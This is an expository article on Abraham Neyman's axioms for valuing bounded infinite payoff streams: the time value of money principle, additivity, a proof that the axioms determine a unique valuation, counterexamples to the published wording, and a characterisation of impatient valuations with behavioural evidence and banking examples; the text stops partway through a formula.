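# Axiomatic preferences over infinite payoff streams, and policies that stay near-optimal when time preference is slightly misspecified

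## Payoff streams, time preference and Markov decision processes

Many decisions have consequences with no fixed end. A government deciding whether to build a sea wall, or a fishing community setting its quota, chooses between sequences of yearly gains and losses. To compare these sequences, the decision maker needs a rule for how much each year counts. Economists usually use a discount rate, which reduces a payoff's weight by a fixed percentage for every period of delay. Once the rate is settled, the decision maker can calculate the best plan.

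Hardly anyone knows the rate exactly, though. Drupp and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed over 200 experts on the rate that governments should apply to long-term public projects. The experts disagreed about the procedure and the number, although more than three-quarters would accept the median figure of 2 percent. The members of a firm, a regulator or a government may also weigh near and distant years differently from one another, as Neyman (2026) points out in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, and then there may be no single rate to discover. This matters because a plan that is best at one rate is not always nearly best at similar rates. The theory described here is about when it is.

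### A bank and its yield curve

The main source for the theory is *Additive valuations of streams of payoffs* (2023) by Abraham Neyman, a game theorist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He illustrates the problem with a bank choosing its portfolio. The bank's assets are mostly loans, and its liabilities are mostly deposits and the bonds it has issued. Each has its own maturity and payment schedule, so the portfolio is a long sequence of payments in and out. The bank's economic value is the present value of that sequence, which depends on the yield curve, the interest rate for each length of time.

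Suppose the bank holds a claim to 100 due in ten years. The claim is worth 74.4 today at an interest rate of 3 percent and 61.4 at 5 percent. The same rise in the rate lowers the value of a claim to 100 due in one year only from 97.1 to 95.2. So if the bank has financed ten-year loans with one-year deposits and interest rates at all maturities rise by two percentage points, its assets lose much more value than its liabilities.

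The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, prescribes six shifts of the yield curve that banks should use to measure their exposure to interest rate risk. Two move the whole curve up or down in parallel, two move mainly the short rates, and two make the curve steeper or flatter. The Committee's *Recalibration of shocks in the interest rate risk in the banking book* (2024) set the parallel shifts at 2 percentage points for the US dollar, 1 for the yen and 2.75 for the pound. Its *Interest rate risk in the banking book* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, also requires banks to set limits on how much of this risk they will carry.

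A bank in this position wants a high value at today's curve and limited losses if the curve turns out to be different. Neyman regards this as essentially approximate optimisation over a range of ways of weighting time. He adds that, because the curve keeps moving, the bank would also like to adjust its portfolio gradually and not overturn it at every change. The analogy is loose in that supervisors choose the size of the shift in advance, whereas Neyman's theorems guarantee only that some margin of error is safe, and it may be very small.

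### Streams and rankings of streams

A payoff stream is an infinite sequence of real numbers g = (g_1, g_2, g_3, ...), where g_t is the payoff in period t. The theory covers bounded streams, whose payoffs all lie between two fixed numbers. Without a bound, even an ordinary discounted sum can be infinite. For example, if payoffs double every period and the discount rate is below one half, the discounted terms grow and their sum is infinite. The payoffs may be sums of money, but economists often interpret g_t as the utility of what someone consumes in period t. Then adding payoffs across periods does not imply that a second million is worth as much as the first.

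One adds two streams period by period, and multiplies a stream by a number in the same way. A few simple streams do most of the work in what follows:

- The perpetuity of c pays c in every period. Neyman writes **1** for the perpetuity of 1, so the perpetuity of c is c**1**.
- The unit stream e_t pays 1 in period t and nothing in any other period.
- The tail stream **1**_{>n} pays nothing in the first n periods and 1 in every period after that.

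The perpetuity of 1 is the sum of e_1, ..., e_n and **1**_{>n} for every n. This identity can be used to separate how much a decision maker cares about the first n periods from how much they care about all later periods.

A preference relation ranks streams by specifying, for any two streams g and h, whether g is at least as good as h. If each is at least as good as the other, the decision maker is indifferent between them. A function u that assigns a number to every stream represents the preference if u(g) ≥ u(h) exactly when g is at least as good as h.

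Representation in this sense is a weak requirement, because only the order of the numbers matters. Suppose u gives three streams the values 1, 2 and 3. The cube of u gives them 1, 8 and 27 and represents the same ranking. The second-best stream falls short of the best by 1 under u and by 19 under its cube. Economists call a function used only for its order an ordinal utility. Because "within ε of the best" has no meaning for an ordinal utility, a theory of approximately optimal plans needs something more.

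Near-optimality is meaningful if differences in u are meaningful, in which case u is a cardinal utility. The functions in Neyman's theory assign the value c to a stream that pays c in every period, and they value the sum of two streams at the sum of their values. For such a function, Neyman notes, u(g) − u(h) is the one number c for which the decision maker is indifferent between g and h + c**1**, the stream h with c added to the payoff in every period. If a plan is within 0.02 of the best, a raise of at most 0.02 per period would therefore make up the shortfall. This makes ε easy to interpret, because it is in the same unit as the payoffs.

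### Averaging and discounting

Two families of such functions run through the whole subject. The n-period average u_n gives equal weight to each of the first n periods and ignores the rest:

u_n(g) = (g_1 + g_2 + ... + g_n) / n

The discounted valuation u_r, with a discount rate r above 0 and at most 1, gives every period a share of the weight that shrinks by the factor 1 − r each time:

u_r(g) = r·g_1 + r(1 − r)·g_2 + r(1 − r)²·g_3 + ...

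The factor r makes the weights add up to 1, so a perpetuity of c is worth c. An interest rate of i per period corresponds to 1 − r = 1/(1 + i), so 3 percent interest means an r of about 0.029. Under either function, the value of e_t is the weight on period t. The two functions treat the distant future differently, since the tail **1**_{>100} is worth nothing under u_100 but 0.99^100, or about 0.37, under u_r with r = 0.01.

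The stream g = (6, 0, 3, 0, 0, ...) has a three-period average of 3. The stream h = (0, 3, 9, 0, 0, ...) pays more but later, and its average is 4, so h ranks higher under u_3. At r = 0.5, the discounted value of g is 0.5 × 6 + 0.125 × 3 = 3.375 and that of h is 0.25 × 3 + 0.125 × 9 = 1.875, so a decision maker with that rate should take g. Once r falls below about 0.22, h has the higher discounted value.

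Anyone whose true discount rate is close to 0.22 may easily choose the wrong one of these two streams, but would lose little, because the two are worth almost the same near that rate. Other mistakes can lose much more. Neyman compares the perpetuity of 1, which is worth 1 at every discount rate, with streams that pay 2 in period 1 and in some number of the even periods, and nothing otherwise. If the payments stop after period 1,000, such a stream is worth 1.015 at a rate of 1 percent, 0.63 at 0.1 percent, and less than 0.1 at 0.01 percent. Someone who was sure the rate was 1 percent and chose this stream over the perpetuity would gain 0.015 if they were right, but lose over 0.9 if the rate was really 0.01 percent.

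Whether a hundredfold fall in the rate is a slight error depends on how we measure the distance between two weightings of time. The error is large if measured by the ratio of the two rates, but the rates themselves differ by less than one percentage point, and the weight on any single period differs by less than 0.01. These small differences add up because they have the same sign over many hundreds of periods. The choice of measure is therefore substantive, and much of the strength of Neyman's result depends on it.

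### Markov decision processes

So far the streams on offer have been a bare list. In most real problems the decision maker acts repeatedly, and today's action affects what will be possible tomorrow. The standard model of this is the finite Markov decision process, which is the one-player case of what game theorists call a stochastic game. It has four ingredients:

- a finite set of states;
- a finite set of actions;
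- a payoff for each combination of state and action;
- a transition rule, which gives for each such combination the probabilities of the next state.

In every period the decision maker observes the current state, chooses an action and receives the payoff. The next state is then drawn at random according to the transition rule.

One example is a fishery whose stock is either healthy or depleted. When the stock is healthy, light fishing gives a payoff of 2 and leaves it healthy, while heavy fishing gives 4 and depletes it with probability 1/2. When the stock is depleted, fishing gives 1 and leaves it depleted, while resting gives 0 and lets it recover with probability 1/4.

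A policy is a complete plan for choosing actions, and each choice may depend on the current state and everything that has happened before. A pure policy specifies a definite action each time, while a randomised policy (Neyman's term is behavioural) assigns a probability to each action. A Markov policy depends only on the date and the current state. An example is "fish lightly until period 20 and heavily after that", provided it also specifies what to do with a depleted stock. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it treats a healthy fishery the same way in period 5 as in period 5,000. The fishery has four pure stationary policies, since there are two states and two actions in each. The policy "fish lightly once the stock has collapsed twice" is neither stationary nor Markov, because it requires a record of the past.

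Because transitions between states are random, a policy produces a probability distribution over streams rather than a single stream. If the stock starts healthy and the community fishes heavily until the stock is depleted, then keeps fishing afterwards, the actual payoffs are (4, 1, 1, 1, ...) with probability 1/2, (4, 4, 1, 1, ...) with probability 1/4, and so on. The expected payoffs in each period are (4, 2.5, 1.75, 1.375, ...), which fall towards 1. Light fishing gives (2, 2, 2, ...) with certainty. The heavy policy has the higher value at discount rates above 0.2, and the light policy does at rates below 0.2.

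Neyman first proves his result for a decision maker who judges a policy by its stream of expected payoffs. This assumption concerns attitudes to risk as well as to time. He later generalises the result to a decision maker who values each possible stream and then takes the expectation of those values.

The set of expected streams is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its members. Suppose one policy yields the expected stream g and another yields h. We can construct a third policy by tossing a coin before the first period that lands heads with probability α, then following the first policy throughout if it lands heads and the second throughout if it lands tails. The expected payoff in period t is then αg_t + (1 − α)h_t, so the third policy's expected stream is the blend αg + (1 − α)h. If the community uses a fair coin to choose between light and heavy fishing, its expected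 stream is (3, 2.25, 1.875, ...), halfway between the two original streams.

The community tosses the coin only once, before play begins. If it tossed a fresh coin in every period in which the stock was healthy, its expected payoff in period 2 would be 2.5 instead of 2.25, because it would sometimes switch between light and heavy fishing. A randomised policy with memory can still reproduce the single toss by choosing light or heavy fishing with equal chances in period 1, then repeating that choice for as long as the stock is healthy. Neyman points out that players who remember the whole course of play can always replace an initial toss with a randomised policy in this way. Convexity will allow a decision maker to move gradually from one policy to another as the weighting of time changes, by shifting α a little at a time.

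### The two questions

The first question is which preferences over streams are reasonable. Neyman starts from general conditions instead of considering only averaging and discounting, since their familiarity is a poor reason to exclude other preferences. The central condition, the time value of money principle, is roughly that one stream is at least as good as another if its running total is never lower. The second question is when a single policy is close to the best for every preference near a given one, so that a small mistake about the weighting of time does little harm. Answering the first question gives a definite set of preferences, each with a cardinal utility, which makes it possible to define "near" in the second.

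Neyman worked on the two questions together for years. In October 2015 he presented *Additive Valuations of Streams of Payoffs* (2015) at Bar-Ilan University, with an abstract about additive functions on streams. Less than two weeks later, for a seminar at the Hebrew University (2015), he described the same functions as ordinal utilities. The discussion paper (2018) presents the first half as a characterisation of preferences, as does a version dated February 2021. He submitted the article in March 2021 to *Theoretical Economics*, which accepted it in February 2022 and printed it in January 2023. The earlier abstracts singled out only impatient preferences, for which the distant future is negligible. The published abstract adds patient preferences, for which only the distant future matters. His paper of July 2026 extends the second question from a single decision maker to several players,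 each of whom may also be wrong about how the others weigh time.

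## The axioms and the single number they assign to a stream

Neyman imposes five conditions on a preference over bounded streams. Together they guarantee that every stream has exactly one equally good perpetuity, whose payoff is taken as the stream's value. For example, someone who is indifferent between the stream (6, 0, 3, 0, ...) and 3.375 in every period values that stream at 3.375. The time value of money principle and additivity are by far the most restrictive conditions, and most objections concern them. Below, g ~ h means the decision maker is indifferent between g and h.

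### The time value of money principle

Under this principle, a stream g is at least as good as h if its running total is at least as high in every period, that is, if g_1 + ... + g_s ≥ h_1 + ... + h_s for every s. For example, if g = (3, 0, 1, 0, ...) and h = (1, 1, 2, 0, ...), the running totals of g are 3, 3, 4, 4, ... and those of h are 1, 2, 4, 4, ..., so g must be at least as good. The principle implies that raising the payoff in any period never makes a stream worse, and neither does moving a positive payoff to an earlier period. It does not rank streams whose running totals cross. For instance, (6, 0, 3, 0, ...) is ahead of (0, 3, 9, 0, ...) for two periods and behind it from the third, so a decision maker may prefer either.

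An older condition, the time-preference principle, requires only that a payoff of 1 in any period be at least as good as 1 in the next. For streams with finitely many non-zero payoffs, that condition, additivity and the rule that more is never worse are enough to give the comparison of running totals. Neyman's principle also covers moving infinitely many payoffs at once. It implies that (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) is at least as good as the perpetuity of 1, and the perpetuity of 1 is at least as good as (0, 2, 0, 2, ...). This matters for someone who cares only about the distant future, because a payoff in any single period is worth nothing to them and we can't learn their preferences by comparing one period with the next.

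Neyman defends the principle as natural when saving is costless. Whoever receives g can then reproduce h. In the example above, they receive 3 in period 1, spend 1 and save 2. They spend 1 of their savings in period 2, and in period 3 they add the new payoff of 1 to the remaining 1 and spend 2. They can always do this without borrowing if the running total of g never falls behind that of h. The argument doesn't assume that anyone is impatient, but it does assume that savings keep their value. This is roughly true of money in a safe account but not of fresh fish.

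It is not true of utility either, because if g_t is someone's enjoyment in year t, they cannot store this year's enjoyment for later. The principle for money and the principle for utility can conflict. Suppose someone earns 100 this year and nothing next year, the utility of an income is its square root, and next year's utility counts for 0.9 of this year's. A bonus of 21 this year raises utility from 10 to 11. The same bonus next year adds 0.9 × √21, or about 4.1. The later bonus therefore gives a higher sum of discounted utilities, although its running total of money never exceeds that of the earlier bonus.

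Baucells and Sarin (1999), in *A Paradox in Time Preference*, show that this can happen when utility is strictly concave, so that each extra unit of income adds less utility than the last. They consider the result paradoxical and recommend calculating an income stream's present value before applying a utility function. This seems right for income, since the person in the example could take the bonus now and save it. But it provides no argument for the principle when the payoffs are themselves utilities.

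Some philosophers go further and reject any preference for earlier over later utility. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that the date of someone's happiness does not affect its value, except insofar as later happiness is less certain. In 1928 the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote that discounting later enjoyments is ethically indefensible.

The time value of money principle is compatible with Ramsey and Sidgwick's view, because it only requires earlier payoffs to be at least as good. The ten-period average gives periods 1 and 10 the same weight, and some preferences that satisfy all five conditions treat every period alike. Such preferences must give each period zero weight, because if the weight were positive, enough periods would together be worth more than the perpetuity of 1, which contains them all. A decision maker with these preferences would therefore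 not mind losing any amount in period 1. Ramsey and Sidgwick may have good reason to dislike that consequence, but it comes from assigning a single number to an infinite stream, not from favouring the present.

The principle does exclude a strict preference for receiving the better payoff later, which many people have. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners. Of the 86 percent who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, 80 percent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than in two. But when offered both dinners and asked which to have first, 57 percent chose the Greek one. If the French dinner is worth 2 and the Greek dinner 1, the running totals are 2, 3 for French first and 1, 3 for Greek first, so the majority preferred the stream that accumulates more slowly.

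In another study, Loewenstein and Prelec had people rate 30 orderings of the same five weekends, some boring and some enjoyable. They fitted a discounting formula to each person's ratings, and for 65 percent of people the fitted weights rose over time. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.38, but it fell to 0.08 when they required the weights not to rise, as the time value of money principle does. *Negative Time Preference* similarly reports that most people regard a steadily worsening series as close to the least attractive ordering.

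One reply is that the numbers leave out the pleasure of looking forward to the French dinner, which is part of the payoff and comes in the first month. This reply is less convincing for money. *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 2008) cites an earlier survey in which 83 percent of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. With equal yearly steps, both salaries add up to $125,000, but the falling salary is $4,000 ahead after one year and $6,000 ahead after two. Its recipient could save the difference and reproduce the rising salary, with interest left over.

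The respondents may have made a mistake, valued the sense of progress, or doubted that they would save the money. Loewenstein and Prelec include rising wages among the social arrangements that help people defer gratification. Saving takes effort for someone who has to resist the temptation to spend, so the wage survey may show that Neyman's premise is false for many people rather than that his principle is wrong when the premise holds.

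The preference for improvement also depends on how researchers ask. Frederick and Loewenstein had 100 people awaiting jury duty in Pittsburgh distribute 30 films, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. Across the three tasks, 47 percent of the sequences were roughly flat, 26 percent improved and 27 percent declined. They also found no preference for improvement when they asked people to put prices on sequences. They suggest that choosing between a rising and a falling sequence draws attention to the trend, while an allocation task makes people think of dividing things equally. The principle poorly describes how people choose between sequences on a questionnaire, but these choices may not be stable enough to tell us what people would want on reflection. I expect the principle to be hard to reject for a bank or a finance ministry, which can save and is deciding about money.

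### Additivity

Suppose g ~ a**1** and h ~ b**1**, so that g is as good as a perpetuity of a and h is as good as a perpetuity of b. Additivity requires that g + h ~ (a + b)**1**. For someone who discounts at r = 0.5, for example, (4, 0, 0, ...) is as good as 2 in every period and (0, 4, 0, ...) is as good as 1. Their sum, (4, 4, 0, ...), is as good as 3 in every period, as additivity requires.

Additivity is easiest to justify for tradable claims. A dealer might exchange g for a perpetuity of 2 and h for a perpetuity of 1, but exchange the two together for a perpetuity of 2.5. The dealer would then end up with 3 per period by trading them separately and only 2.5 by trading them together. A bank avoids this inconsistency by valuing its loans and deposits one by one and adding up the values. When payoffs are utilities, Neyman instead cites classic axioms by Gérard Debreu and Peter Fishburn,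 under which overall utility is linear in the utilities of the separate periods.

Additivity implies that adding the same stream to two others cannot reverse their ranking. Loewenstein and Prelec tested a version of this with 51 visitors to a Chicago museum, who planned their Saturday dinners for five weekends. When four dinners were at home and one was at a French restaurant, 88 percent preferred the French dinner on the third weekend rather than the first. Loewenstein and Prelec then replaced the last dinner at home with a lobster dinner in both plans, and 51 percent preferred the French dinner on the first weekend. At least 39 percent of the visitors must therefore have reversed their ranking. Loewenstein and Prelec attribute this to a wish to spread good events evenly.

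Their own model separates the wish for even spreading from the preference for improvement. It compares the running total of utility with what it would be if utility accumulated at an even pace. A sequence scores higher on improvement the further its running total lags behind the even pace, which is almost the reverse of the time value of money principle. This improvement term is additive, so a person who only likes improvement can satisfy additivity while violating the time value of money principle. The term for spreading uses the absolute size of each gap, whether the running total is ahead or behind. Absolute values do not add up across sequences, so a wish for even spreading violates additivity.

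Additivity also links gains and losses: since g and −g sum to zero, the value of −g must be minus the value of g. Someone who would rather have a pleasure now than later must therefore prefer to have an equal pain later rather than now. In Frederick and Loewenstein's allocation task, how people scheduled their massages was almost unrelated to how they scheduled their headaches, with a correlation of 0.03, and 0.05 in a second study with 90 MIT undergraduates. According to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), a central assumption of the standard model is that a single discount rate can combine all the different motives behind choices over time. Neyman's conditions allow many more patterns of weights than one discount rate does, but they still require the same weights for pleasures and pains.

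Habits cause a similar problem, because the value of consuming 4 can depend on what came before. A person used to consuming 10 may find 4 painful, while someone who has always consumed 4 may be content. One can often handle this by redefining the payoff. In a Markov decision process, the payoff can depend on the state, and the state can include last year's consumption. The payoff from consuming 4 is then lower after a year of 10 than after a year of 4, and preferences may be additive in these payoffs even though they are not additive in consumption.

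Concern for equality between periods is only partly compatible with additivity. If utility is the square root of consumption, consuming 9 and then 1 gives a total utility of 3 + 1 = 4, while consuming 5 twice gives about 4.47. An additive preference over utilities can therefore favour equal consumption, but it cannot favour equal utilities. For example, a planner who judges a stream by its worst period violates additivity, because this planner values (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) at 0 but their sum, (2, 2, 2, 2, ...), at 2. Frederick and Loewenstein list equity among a person's successive selves as a separate motive from diminishing marginal utility, and some people would apply the same idea to generations, but additivity excludes both concerns.

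These defences conflict somewhat. Treating payoffs as utilities helps additivity accommodate habits and unequal consumption, but a decision maker cannot save utility, so the argument for the time value of money principle no longer applies. The two conditions are most convincing together when payoffs are money and the decision maker can save and trade.

### An equally good perpetuity

The next condition is that for every stream g there is a number a with g ~ a**1**. Neyman assumes this for infinite streams and calls it Wold's condition, after the statistician Herman Wold, who derived a similar property for bundles of finitely many goods.

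The condition is plausible because payoffs are bounded. If every payoff in g lies between 0 and 10, then by the time value of money principle, g is at least as good as the perpetuity of 0 and no better than the perpetuity of 10. As we raise the perpetuity from 0 to 10, we would expect the decision maker to be indifferent between it and g at some point.

Someone with strict priorities may never reach such a point. Suppose a council ranks streams by their long-run average payoff and uses the payoff in period 1 only to break ties. The stream (1, 0, 0, ...) has a long-run average of 0, so every perpetuity above 0 is better and every perpetuity below 0 is worse. The perpetuity of 0 has the same average but loses the tie-break, so no perpetuity is exactly as good as the stream. One reply is that the council's priorities are extreme, since it would give up any payoff in period 1, however large,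 to gain a millionth per period forever.

The condition is still a substantive restriction. As Neyman notes, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a ranking can treat all periods alike and also count every gain as an improvement. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra later proved that no function assigning a real number to each stream can do both. Anyone who considers both properties essential should therefore reject Wold's condition or one of the other conditions.

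A committee may also violate the condition simply because its members disagree. They might all prefer g to a perpetuity of 2 and a perpetuity of 3 to g, yet disagree about every perpetuity in between. If the committee ranks streams only when it is unanimous, it judges no perpetuity to be exactly as good as g. Neyman handles such cases by giving each member a separate valuation and looking for a plan that is nearly best for all of them. In a finite Markov decision process, such a plan always exists if the valuations are close enough.

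### Nontriviality and transitivity

Nontriviality requires that the decision maker strictly prefer some stream to some other. It excludes only a person who is indifferent between all streams, and who therefore finds (5, 5, 5, ...) no better than (0, 0, 0, ...). The condition is hard to object to, since such a person has no decision problem. Combined with the other conditions, it implies that every increase in a perpetuity is a strict improvement.

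Transitivity requires that if f is at least as good as g and g is at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h. The usual defence is that someone who strictly prefers f to g, g to h and h to f would pay a little for each exchange and end up where they started with less money.

A familiar objection to transitivity is that people cannot notice very small differences. Someone might be indifferent between 2.00 and 2.01 per period, between 2.01 and 2.02, and so on, but clearly prefer 3 to 2, which transitivity forbids. The theory can still account for unnoticed differences by giving the streams slightly different values and treating a difference below some ε as too small to matter.

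Loewenstein and Prelec describe choices that look intransitive. They asked 48 people to schedule one weekend with an unpleasant aunt and another with friends. When the two weekends were consecutive, 43 people chose to see the aunt first. When the weekends were 26 weeks apart, only 25 did, so at least 18 people must have changed the order. If these people would see the aunt first on any two consecutive weekends, additivity and transitivity together imply that they would also see her first when the gap is 26 weeks. Additivity seems more likely to be the axiom that fails, because Loewenstein and Prelec attribute the result to people judging events that are close together as one sequence and events that are far apart separately.

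### From the conditions to a valuation

A valuation is a function u on bounded streams with three properties. It is additive, so u(g + h) = u(g) + u(h). It assigns the value 1 to the constant stream of 1s. It also obeys the time value of money principle, so u(g) ≥ u(h) whenever the running total of g is always at least as large as that of h. Neyman (2026) starts directly from valuations and explains the second property as a convenience that puts all constant streams on a common scale.

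Proposition 1 of the 2023 article connects valuations to preferences. If a preference satisfies the five conditions, then exactly one valuation represents it. Neyman does not print a proof, but a short one is available:

1. **A higher perpetuity is strictly better.** The time value of money principle makes it at least as good. Suppose it were only equally good, so that a**1** ~ b**1** for some a > b. Adding the perpetuity of −b to both sides gives c**1** ~ **0**, where c = a − b and **0** is the stream that pays nothing. By additivity, the perpetuities of 2c, 3c and so on are also as good as **0**, and so are those of −c, −2c and so on. Every bounded stream lies between two of these perpetuities, so by transitivity every stream is as good as **0**. This contradicts nontriviality.
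2. **The equally good perpetuity is unique.** Wold's condition provides at least one for each g. If g were as good as the perpetuities of both a and b, transitivity would make those perpetuities equally good, and step 1 implies that a = b. Let v(g) be this unique number.
3. **The function v represents the preference.** If v(g) ≥ v(h), then g is as good as the perpetuity of v(g), which is at least as good as the perpetuity of v(h), which is as good as h. So g is at least as good as h. If v(g) < v(h), the same chain in reverse, with a strict preference between the perpetuities, makes h strictly better.
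4. **The function v is a valuation.** Additivity of the preference gives v(g + h) = v(g) + v(h). The perpetuity of 1 is as good as itself, so v(**1**) = 1. And if the running total of g is never behind that of h, then g is at least as good as h, so v(g) ≥ v(h) by step 3.
5. **No other valuation represents the preference.** Let w be a valuation that does. Since g is as good as the perpetuity of v(g), w must give them the same value. A valuation gives the perpetuity of c the value c, so w(g) = v(g).

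Step 5 uses the linearity of a valuation, meaning that multiplying a stream by any real number multiplies its value by the same number. For fractions, this follows from additivity. Two copies of half of g add up to g, so half of g has half the value. For other numbers, we also need the rule that more is never worse. With that rule, if two streams differ by at most 0.01 in every period, their values differ by at most 0.01, so a slight change in the multiplier cannot make the value jump.

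The valuation is unique, so near-optimality has a definite measure. For instance, the cube of v is not a valuation, because it gives the perpetuity of 2 the value 8 instead of 2. Completeness, the requirement that the decision maker can compare any two streams, is a consequence of the proof's assumptions rather than one of them, because any two values are comparable.

### Two problems with the published wording

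The proof above uses additivity as Neyman states it in the introduction to his article, in terms of indifference. The formal definition in Section 2.5 is weaker, requiring only that if g is at least as good as a**1** and h is at least as good as b**1**, then g + h is at least as good as (a + b)**1**. Proposition 1 is false under this definition. The counterexample below does not come from a published critique, but it is easy to check.

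Suppose a decision maker is unsure whether a project will last one period or two, and cautiously values each stream at the lower of its one-period average u_1 and its two-period average u_2.

| Stream | u_1 | u_2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0, ...) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0, ...) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 0, ...) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

This preference is complete, transitive and nontrivial. It obeys the time value of money principle because both averages do, and each stream is as good as the perpetuity of its value. It also meets the weaker definition of additivity, since the value of a sum is never below the sum of the values. The first two streams in the table add up to the third. Any valuation representing this preference would have to give the three streams the values 0, 1 and 2, but 0 and 1 do not add up to 2, so no such valuation exists.

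The stronger definition excludes this decision maker, for whom combining the two streams hedges against not knowing how long the project will last. This restriction matters because such caution is a natural response to uncertainty about how to weigh time. Neyman keeps each possible valuation additive and deals with the uncertainty separately.

Section 2.5 also allows the preference in Proposition 1 to be "complete (alternatively, transitive)". The proof shows that transitivity is enough, but completeness is not. One counterexample is a preference that ranks (0, 3, 9, 0, ...) above (6, 0, 3, 0, ...) but otherwise matches the preference of someone who discounts at r = 0.5. That person values the first stream at 1.875 and the second at 3.375, and so ranks them the other way.

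The new preference is still complete and nontrivial. The time value of money principle still holds because it does not rank the two streams, whose running totals cross. Both forms of additivity and Wold's condition also still hold, because they only involve comparisons with perpetuities and neither stream is a perpetuity. Yet the decision maker now prefers (6, 0, 3, 0, ...) to the perpetuity of 2, the perpetuity of 2 to (0, 3, 9, 0, ...), and (0, 3, 9, 0, ...) to (6, 0, 3, 0, ...), a cycle that no function can represent.

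Both problems disappear if one assumes transitivity and states additivity in terms of indifference. They do not affect Neyman's later theorems, which start from valuations rather than preferences.

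## Impatient valuations: weights that never increase

Every impatient valuation calculates the value of a stream by multiplying the payoff in each period by a fixed weight and adding up the results, although the definition of a valuation contains no such formula. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and never increase from one period to the next. Impatient valuations are a large group that includes averaging and discounting.

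Neyman calls a valuation u impatient if u(**1**_{>n}), the value of receiving 1 in every period after n, shrinks to zero as n grows. At a discount rate of 1 percent per period, this value is 0.00004 for n = 1,000. The name is slightly misleading, because the value can shrink arbitrarily slowly. At a discount rate of one millionth per period, it is still 0.999 for n = 1,000, yet the valuation counts as impatient.

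### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 of the 2023 article characterises these valuations. A function u on bounded streams is an impatient valuation if and only if there are weights w_1 ≥ w_2 ≥ w_3 ≥ ... ≥ 0, adding up to 1, such that for every stream g

u(g) = w_1·g_1 + w_2·g_2 + w_3·g_3 + ...

To prove the first half, start with an impatient valuation u and recover its weights:

1. Let w_t = u(e_t), the value of receiving 1 in period t and nothing else. The running total of e_t is never behind that of e_{t+1}, and the running total of e_{t+1} is never behind that of the stream of zeros. The time value of money principle therefore gives w_t ≥ w_{t+1} ≥ 0.
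2. The stream (g_1, ..., g_n, 0, 0, ...) is the sum of g_1e_1, ..., g_ne_n. By additivity, and the linearity that follows from it, its value is w_1g_1 + ... + w_ng_n.
3. Suppose every payoff in g is between −K and K. The rest of the stream, from period n + 1 onwards, then lies between −K**1**_{>n} and K**1**_{>n}. Since more is never worse, its value is between −K·u(**1**_{>n}) and K·u(**1**_{>n}). Impatience makes both bounds shrink to zero, so the sums in step 2 converge to u(g).
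4. The perpetuity of 1 has the value 1, so the formula implies that the weights add up to 1.

The proof needs impatience only in step 3, to show that the weights add up to 1. Additivity lets us split a stream into finitely many pieces and add their values, but one of those pieces is always an infinite remainder. If the remainder kept some value however late it began, the weights would add up to less than 1.

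By Step 3, if the discount rate is 1 percent, the first 1,000 payoffs determine the value of every stream with payoffs between −10 and 10 to within 0.0005. A planner can therefore choose this cut-off before knowing which of these streams are available.

The second half of the proof starts with weights that satisfy the conditions and defines u by the formula. The sum is finite because payoffs are bounded and the weights add up to 1. The valuation u is additive and gives the perpetuity of 1 the value 1. The value of **1**_{>n} is w_{n+1} + w_{n+2} + ..., which shrinks to zero as n grows because the weights have a finite sum. Only the time value of money principle remains to be proved, and for this Neyman rewrites the formula in terms of running totals.

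### Summation by parts

Let G_t = g_1 + ... + g_t be the running total of g. Each payoff is the difference between two successive running totals, g_t = G_t − G_{t−1}, with G_0 = 0. Substituting this into the first T terms of the formula and collecting the terms that contain the same running total gives

w_1g_1 + ... + w_Tg_T = (w_1 − w_2)G_1 + (w_2 − w_3)G_2 + ... + (w_{T−1} − w_T)G_{T−1} + w_T·G_T

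This rearrangement is called summation by parts. The last term, w_T·G_T, vanishes as T grows, although Neyman does not write out the reason. The running total G_T is at most T·K in size, so it is enough to show that T·w_T shrinks to zero. The weights in the second half of the first T periods are all at least w_T, so together they come to at least T·w_T/2. Their sum must shrink to zero because all the weights add up to 1, and so T·w_T shrinks to zero as well. This leaves

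u(g) = (w_1 − w_2)G_1 + (w_2 − w_3)G_2 + (w_3 − w_4)G_3 + ...

Because the weights never increase, every running total has a nonnegative coefficient. If the running total of g is at least that of h in every period, then each term for g is at least as large as the corresponding term for h, so u(g) ≥ u(h).

For example, let the weights be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with zero weight after period 3. The value of g = (6, 0, 3, 0, ...) is 0.5 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.6. Its first three running totals are 6, 6 and 9, and their coefficients are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, which gives the same value, 1.2 + 0.6 + 1.8 = 3.6. If the first two weights were 0.4 and 0.6, the coefficient of G_1 would be −0.2. A higher total after period 1 would then lower a stream's value, with later totals unchanged, and the decision maker would rather receive 1 in period 2 than in period 1.

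### When comparing neighbouring periods is enough

The proof uses the time value of money principle only to show that more is never worse and that 1 in period t is at least as good as 1 in period t + 1. By Lemma 1 of the 2023 article, an additive function u obeys the whole principle if it is impatient, never falls when payoffs rise, and satisfies u(e_t) ≥ u(e_{t+1}) for every t. The proof is the same as above, since these assumptions give non-increasing weights and the principle then follows by summation by parts.

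Impatience matters when infinitely many payoffs move at once, as when we turn the perpetuity of 1 into (2, 0, 2, 0, ...). After any finite number of moves, infinitely many remain, and additivity alone does not determine their combined effect on value. For an impatient decision maker, the remaining moves affect only a distant tail that is worth almost nothing. The lemma does not extend to decision makers for whom the tail keeps its value.

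Someone who already accepts additivity and impatience therefore has to defend only the claim that receiving a payoff one period earlier is no worse. One can test this claim by asking about two payoffs at a time. It is still restrictive, since the rising weights that Loewenstein and Prelec fitted to most people's ratings of weekends violate it.

### An average of averages

A running total G_n is n times the n-period average u_n(g). Substituting this into the formula for u(g) expresses the valuation entirely in terms of averages:

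w = 1·(w_1 − w_2)·u_1 + 2·(w_2 − w_3)·u_2 + 3·(w_3 − w_4)·u_3 + ...

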